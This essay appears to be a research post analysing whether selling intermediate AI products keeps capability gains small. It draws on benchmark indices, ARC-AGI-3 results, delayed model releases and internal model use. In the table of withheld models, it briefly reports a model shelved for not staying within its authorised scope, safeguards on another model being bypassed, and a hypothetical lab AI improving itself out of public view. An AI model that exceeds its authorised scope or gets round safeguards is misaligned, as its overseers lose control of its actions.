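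Jerry Tworek's complaint is more relevant here than Leike's, which was about safety research, because Tworek had helped lead the work on reasoning models. He left OpenAI in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was prioritizing ChatGPT over longer-term work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this and said foundational research still used most of the company's computing. That doesn't match the estimates by Sevilla and colleagues for 2025, so Chen may have meant most of the computing used for research.

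David Robinson, another former employee, oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of leading models in three and a half years at OpenAI. In October 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He blamed its reliance on iterative deployment, which he described as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

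These accounts are from people who left, and employees who were content had less reason to write one. The accounts make it plausible that frequent launches take staff time and computing power from slower work, but they don't show that OpenAI gave up a larger advance as a result. Even if it did, the researchers took their ideas with them, and someone else could still fund them.

### Laboratories without products

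A product-free laboratory raises money to build very capable AI without selling weaker systems first. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. In June 2024 its founders said that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and only product, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in the spring of 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

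In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever still saw merit in going directly to superintelligence, because a company competing in the market has to make difficult compromises. But he said he might change the plan because the work could take a long time and because he saw value in having very powerful AI out in the world where people can see what it does. Even on the direct route, he expected to release the final system in stages. This brings him somewhat closer to iterative deployment, more for OpenAI's reasons than for revenue. His company had not released a model by then, so outsiders could not compare its steps with OpenAI's.

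Sutskever also argued that his company was less outmatched than it looked, because large laboratories use so much of their computing for customers and product features. The figures for OpenAI support him only partly. Spread over three years, his company's $3 billion is $1 billion a year, about a ninth of what Epoch AI projected for OpenAI's research computing alone in 2025. He also said that testing an idea doesn't take the largest computers, and noted that the experiments behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, ran on no more than 64 chips. That is a fair point about discovering an idea, but building the strongest system with it may still take far more computing.

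Newer companies have not provided a clean comparison either. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that year. By October it was selling Tinker, a service that helps developers adapt existing models, so it went only eight months without a product. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, so he left to start AMI Labs, which is pursuing systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

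Investors who fund AMI Labs' unusual design help to meet the smoothing argument's condition that no promising route stays neglected. This contribution has little to do with the company's sales. But a company alone on such a route would probably have to overcome a large gap in resources to pull ahead. OpenAI's research computing grew about 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a laboratory that spends a ninth as much is nearly four years behind in computing, and its idea would have to make up for at least that gap to put it ahead.

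## How large the steps have been, in released and unreleased models

If profits from intermediate products leave no large gap for one project to cross at once, the top score on a broad measure of AI capability should rise in small steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best measure for this because it covers all the major developers. Epoch AI set the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

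### The records since GPT-4

The table below lists Epoch AI's scores for the models that set a record on release. The last row comes from Epoch AI's separate page on GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026.

| Release date | Model | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
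| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini (o1-preview, the same day, scored 135.8) | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 |
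| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | about 4.5 |

Fourteen of the eighteen steps are smaller than 3 points. The two largest came three months apart in late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Together they cover six of the 42 months and make up nearly a third of the whole rise.

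Starting the list at GPT-4 leaves out the step from GPT-3.5, which was also large. In an earlier edition of the scores, published in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores about 7 points higher than GPT-3.5, which is dated a year earlier. GPT-4 then led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since, with the median leader holding it for about seven weeks.

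Most of the steps are too small to measure reliably. Epoch AI's 90% interval usually extends 2 or 3 points either side of a recent model's score, which is as much as a typical step. In another of Epoch AI's tables, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Fable 5 scores 161.0, so there is no new record in June 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on its own index. Part of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI's record-holder was the more expensive Pro version. Fable 5 is 3.8 points ahead of the standard GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index too.

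A customer who buys from only one developer sees larger steps than the industry as a whole takes. Anthropic's best score rose 4.8 points in twelve days, from 157.7 for Opus 4.8 to 162.5 for Fable 5, while the overall record rose by 0.8. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, calling Fable 5 the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5. Rivals' releases fill the gaps between one developer's models, as should happen under the smoothing argument when several companies spend money on the same route.

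### How many years o1-preview was worth

AI Impacts' formula measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. The natural model to apply it to is o1-preview, OpenAI's first full-sized reasoning model (o1-mini was a smaller version). It scored 5.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 12 weeks (0.23 years) earlier. In December, about half a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 scored 12.7 points above it.

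How large a step appears depends heavily on the earlier rate used for comparison. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier AI Capability Growth Has Nearly Doubled in Pace Since Early 2024* gives the rates before and after a break that Epoch AI places in April 2024. The other two rates below come from the record scores and from Epoch AI's figure for non-reasoning models.

| Earlier rate | Points a year | o1-preview's gain in years of progress | Years ahead of trend, o1-preview | Years ahead of trend, o1 |
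|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All leading models before April 2024 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| All leading models after April 2024 | 15.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

(In the edition of the scores that puts GPT-4 at 125.8, the first rate is 3.3 points a year and o1-preview's gain comes to 1.8 years.)

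None of these rates is obviously the right one. The slowest covers only 15 months and starts with an exceptional model that nobody beat for most of that time. The rate of 8.2 covers a longer period and includes the large step up to GPT-4. The fastest is the easiest to reject, because it includes o1-preview and o1 themselves, which makes their jump look smaller. A forecaster in September 2024 also couldn't have known that rate.

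Later models allow a check without extrapolation. In February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Epoch AI classifies as a non-reasoning model, matched o1-preview with a score of 135.8. Non-reasoning models thus took just under five months to catch up, close to the half-year that the 8.2 rate implies. No model in Epoch AI's series of non-reasoning records, which ends with GPT-4.5 at 137.6, has matched o1.

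Even the largest figure in the table is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the faster progress afterwards probably mattered more than the jump. Since September 2024 the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. By June 2026 that difference had added about 14 points, more than the combined gains of o1-preview and o1. AI Impacts' formula has no term for a lasting change in the rate of progress. The case also doesn't fit either side of the 2021 debate well. The smoothing argument doesn't predict that one idea will more than double the rate of progress, and Yudkowsky's view doesn't predict that the extra progress will arrive in more than a dozen saleable steps.

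### How an index smooths jumps

An index of many tests usually rises more evenly than the individual tests do. Suppose, as a simplification, that an index is the average score on 40 tests. A model that went from 0% to 100% on one test and did not improve on the rest would raise the index by 2.5 points, an increase that would look like that of any other release.

Epoch AI's method is more elaborate than an average. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model at each level of the index:

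expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(x − m)/w))

Here x is the model's index score, m is the index score at which it is expected to get half the marks on the benchmark, and a larger w makes the curve more gradual. If x rises from 3 points below m to 3 points above it, roughly o1-preview's gain, the expected benchmark score rises from 35% to 65% when w is 5 and from 5% to 95% when w is 1. At the recent pace, the record index score rises 6 points in about five months, so the index can rise smoothly while scores on some benchmarks go from near zero to near 100% in that time.

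FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, seems to have followed this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Fable 5 88%. A logistic curve through 10% at Opus 4.5's index score and 88% at Fable 5's predicts 67% for GPT-5.5, not far from the reported 75%. A customer who only wanted hard mathematics would have seen an abrupt change in half a year, but the index shows nothing unusual over that period.

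### A test that went from 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. It tests how efficiently an AI agent learns to handle an interactive environment it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, launched it in March 2026 and reported that people can solve all of its environments. The results below come from the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, and its later pages on each model.

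| Date in 2026 | Best model on comparable terms | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 167 |

From March to September the index record rose by about 8.5 points, a little faster than usual, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose 125-fold. The rankings differ too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter item on the July release, puts Opus 5 "easily" at the top of ARC-AGI-3, but on the index Epoch AI scores it slightly below Fable 5. So the test must measure something the index largely misses.

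The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The higher score shows what a developer can achieve with good software around a model, but only the lower one can be compared with the March score.

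AI Impacts' formula can't give the size of this jump, because the test had no earlier trend to compare it with. The test's efficiency scoring may also exaggerate the change, if an agent that finishes an environment inefficiently earns very little. The scores could then have missed some of the progress made before March.

Probably no one was paying for this skill beforehand. Opus 4.6 had nearly none of it by this measure, yet Anthropic's run rate doubled in the seven weeks after the model came out. Customers were paying for long programming and office jobs in settings that the model already knew or that documents described. The nearest paid use is probably an agent finding its way around a company's own unfamiliar software, where a model that fails almost everywhere on the test can still be useful if given instructions. No product sold mainly for this skill seems to have existed at scores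 of 5% or 10%.

Yudkowsky's supporters can fairly cite this case. A skill went from almost absent to fairly strong in half a year, and sales of weaker versions neither paid for it directly nor gave warning of it. Christiano can reply that he expects fast movement on any measure that developers aren't optimising, and fast catch-up once a neglected field gets attention, as happened with Go. Developers may have started to train for the test after it became public, though outsiders can't tell how much. Revenue did not jump either. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by less than 25% when GPT-6 came out and then stalled, so customers haven't yet paid large sums for whatever ARC-AGI-3 measures.

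### Models that customers could not buy

All these figures date models by release. Four cases from 2026 show how long a developer can have a model working before releasing it.

| Model | Earliest public date | Stated reason for the delay | When customers could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested by METR in March | skill at attacking computer systems | 9 June, as the restricted Fable 5 |
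| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | possible "critical" cybersecurity risk | in stages from 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October | did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September | none known | not on sale in October |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first of these. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, evaluated an early version in March. Anthropic offered the Mythos line only to selected research and cybersecurity organisations until June, when it launched Fable 5 to the public. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic trình làng siêu AI Fable 5 với năng lực suy luận*, a Vietnamese press report, says that Anthropic had judged the technology too strong in cybersecurity for wide release and added new protections first. Fable 5 refuses requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or passes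 them to Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers therefore waited 10 to 14 weeks after METR's test for Fable 5, and on those subjects they still got a model almost 5 points weaker on the index.

They lost it again three days after the launch, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because someone had found a way around its safeguards. Mowshowitz guessed that it would return within two weeks. Anthropic later sold two successors, Fable 5.1 from September and Fable 5.2 by mid-November.

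The size of the hidden step is uncertain. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a third in about seven weeks, so the 16-hour minimum is roughly on trend. But METR considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't rule out a much larger step.

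OpenAI's delay with GPT-6 Astra was shorter, at 27 days between its public warning and the first sale. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, the highest in its rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and let a limited group of organisations use the model two days later, with ChatGPT subscribers and developers to follow within days. It kept the full cyber abilities for a small set of testers.

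OpenAI released its next critical-rated models to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on the same day, 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Eleven weeks earlier, in September, OpenAI had staged a launch because of the same critical rating. It presumably went straight to general sale this time because it had better safeguards.

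OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release after internal safety tests. Customers who wanted a better Astra had to wait for GPT-6.2, which came between two and a half and seven weeks later than the planned October release. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises efficiency as much as skill. That is a large cost reduction for eleven weeks, but a small gain in test score.

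The mathematics model is the most interesting case for Yudkowsky's picture of prototypes far ahead of products. In September OpenAI used it to claim a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October the company published 722 manuscripts written by the model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors. The Next Web reported that OpenAI "has not released" the model. If it hasn't since gone on sale under another name, customers had waited about three months by December. But the market for new theorems is small, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to release the model quickly. A model that excels at mathematics also may not be far ahead in anything that most customers would buy.

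### "Arbitrary decisions about when to release something"

The 2026 delays give an estimate of how much the release decisions that Christiano called arbitrary can change the steps customers see. When the index record is rising at 14 points a year, holding a model for four weeks delays about 1 point of progress, and holding it for 14 weeks delays nearly 4. Most steps in the record are between 0 and 3 points, so release timing could account for nearly all the variation among them.

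Delaying a release can make the public step larger, but it makes the step smaller if competitors are close behind and keep releasing models in the meantime. If the Mythos model that METR tested in March was already as good as Fable 5, it would have beaten the best model then on sale, GPT-5.4 Pro, by 3.9 points had Anthropic sold it at the time. By June OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the step was 0.8 points.

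OpenAI's release decisions made the public steps between reasoning models smaller. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after o1 went on sale to developers, but didn't sell it until April. If the announced version was as good as the one sold later, the best model in existence was 17 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier, and about a year and a half ahead of the trend of 8.2 points a year. Customers got the last 4.4 points from OpenAI four months after the announcement, and by then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already provided nearly half of that 4.4-point gain.

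If OpenAI had sold no reasoning model before o3, and no rival had found the method independently, GPT-4.5 would have been the best model on the market in April 2025, and o3 would have beaten it by 9.4 points. The actual step was 2.4 points. Commercial pressure to sell early explains why customers saw the smaller step, but it did not make the underlying advance smaller, so an outside observer needs to know both numbers.

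The important release delays of 2026 came from safety tests and, in one case, from the government. These reasons for delay get stronger as models become more dangerous, so the gap between what laboratories have and what they sell could grow when it matters most. So far the known gaps are a few weeks or months.

Yudkowsky described a precursor that never becomes a product in a 2021 chat that he and Christiano published. He imagined a laboratory using an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps build smaller AIs. The next generation improves its own design, and the laboratory gives it ten times the computing power while its staff debate whether to tell anyone outside. He stressed that this was only one possible path.

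Laboratories now use unreleased models for AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI has made AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The estimate is for an internal model newer than the one Anthropic sells, although he considers the two reasonably close in ability. The version of the older model that METR tested was also stronger at AI research than the released version. Nobody outside knows about the system in Yudkowsky's story, but METR could examine Anthropic's internal model and publish a figure, which gives governments and the public some warning even without a product.

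### Using a model instead of selling it

A lab might keep its best model because using it is more profitable than selling it. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a forum essay, argues that AI companies will eventually have to do this, because cutting research costs would put them behind and they can't raise prices much when open models catch up in 6 to 12 months. They could instead start their own businesses in fields such as drug development or financial trading, where the industry earns about $200 billion a year.

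The essay mainly argues that a trading advantage loses value as more firms gain it. It proposes that the advantage's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Suppose a model gives one trading firm an edge worth $12 billion a year. With two firms sharing it, the edge would be worth $6 billion a year in total.

| Firms with the edge | Value of the edge to all of them | Value to each firm |
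|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10 | $1.2 billion | $0.12 billion |

A laboratory that sells the model to two firms can earn at most $6 billion, even if it charges them everything they gain. It would earn $12 billion if it used the model in-house. On this assumption, selling to several firms never earns more than in-house use, whatever the laboratory charges.

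Most of what customers buy works differently, because one company can write its software faster without cancelling another's gain from doing the same. If a laboratory keeps a tenth of what each customer saves, and could run one such company just as well itself, selling earns it more once it has more than ten customers of that size. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year.

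A commenter on the essay asks why the owners of shopping centres rent space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Presumably a clothes retailer knows things about selling clothes that a landlord doesn't. Another commenter doubts that the heads of AI laboratories have the skills to manage a pharmaceutical company, and expects them to start with software businesses, which they do have the skills to manage. Trading also takes computing power. The best rate Dylan Patel reported for Anthropic was $50 million of revenue a year per megawatt. At that rate, a laboratory that moved 100 megawatts from customers to its own trading would give up $5 billion of revenue a year.

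The advantage would not last either. A commenter points out that if open models are only 12 months behind, everyone else can do the same a year later. The essay's premise that laboratories will soon run out of investors also looks weaker now that Anthropic, with $131 billion in hand, has filed to go public.

There is little evidence that laboratories already prefer internal use. The essay mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence is trading, but when a commenter asked for the source, the reply was a link to a social media post. It also cites the laboratories' work with trading firms and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a company that could help with drug discovery. Neither required any laboratory to stop selling models.

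Keeping a model private makes the most sense in AI research, because a laboratory that sells its best model also gives its rivals a better research tool. The advantage depends on how much better the private model is than the ones rivals can already use. If, hypothetically, the models on sale made research 1.7 times as fast and the private one made it 1.9 times as fast, three months of exclusive use would gain the laboratory 0.6 months of extra research, but it would forgo three months of sales from the new model. Keeping the model private would then be a poor choice unless the extra speed compounds or the private model is much further ahead than the ones METR has examined.
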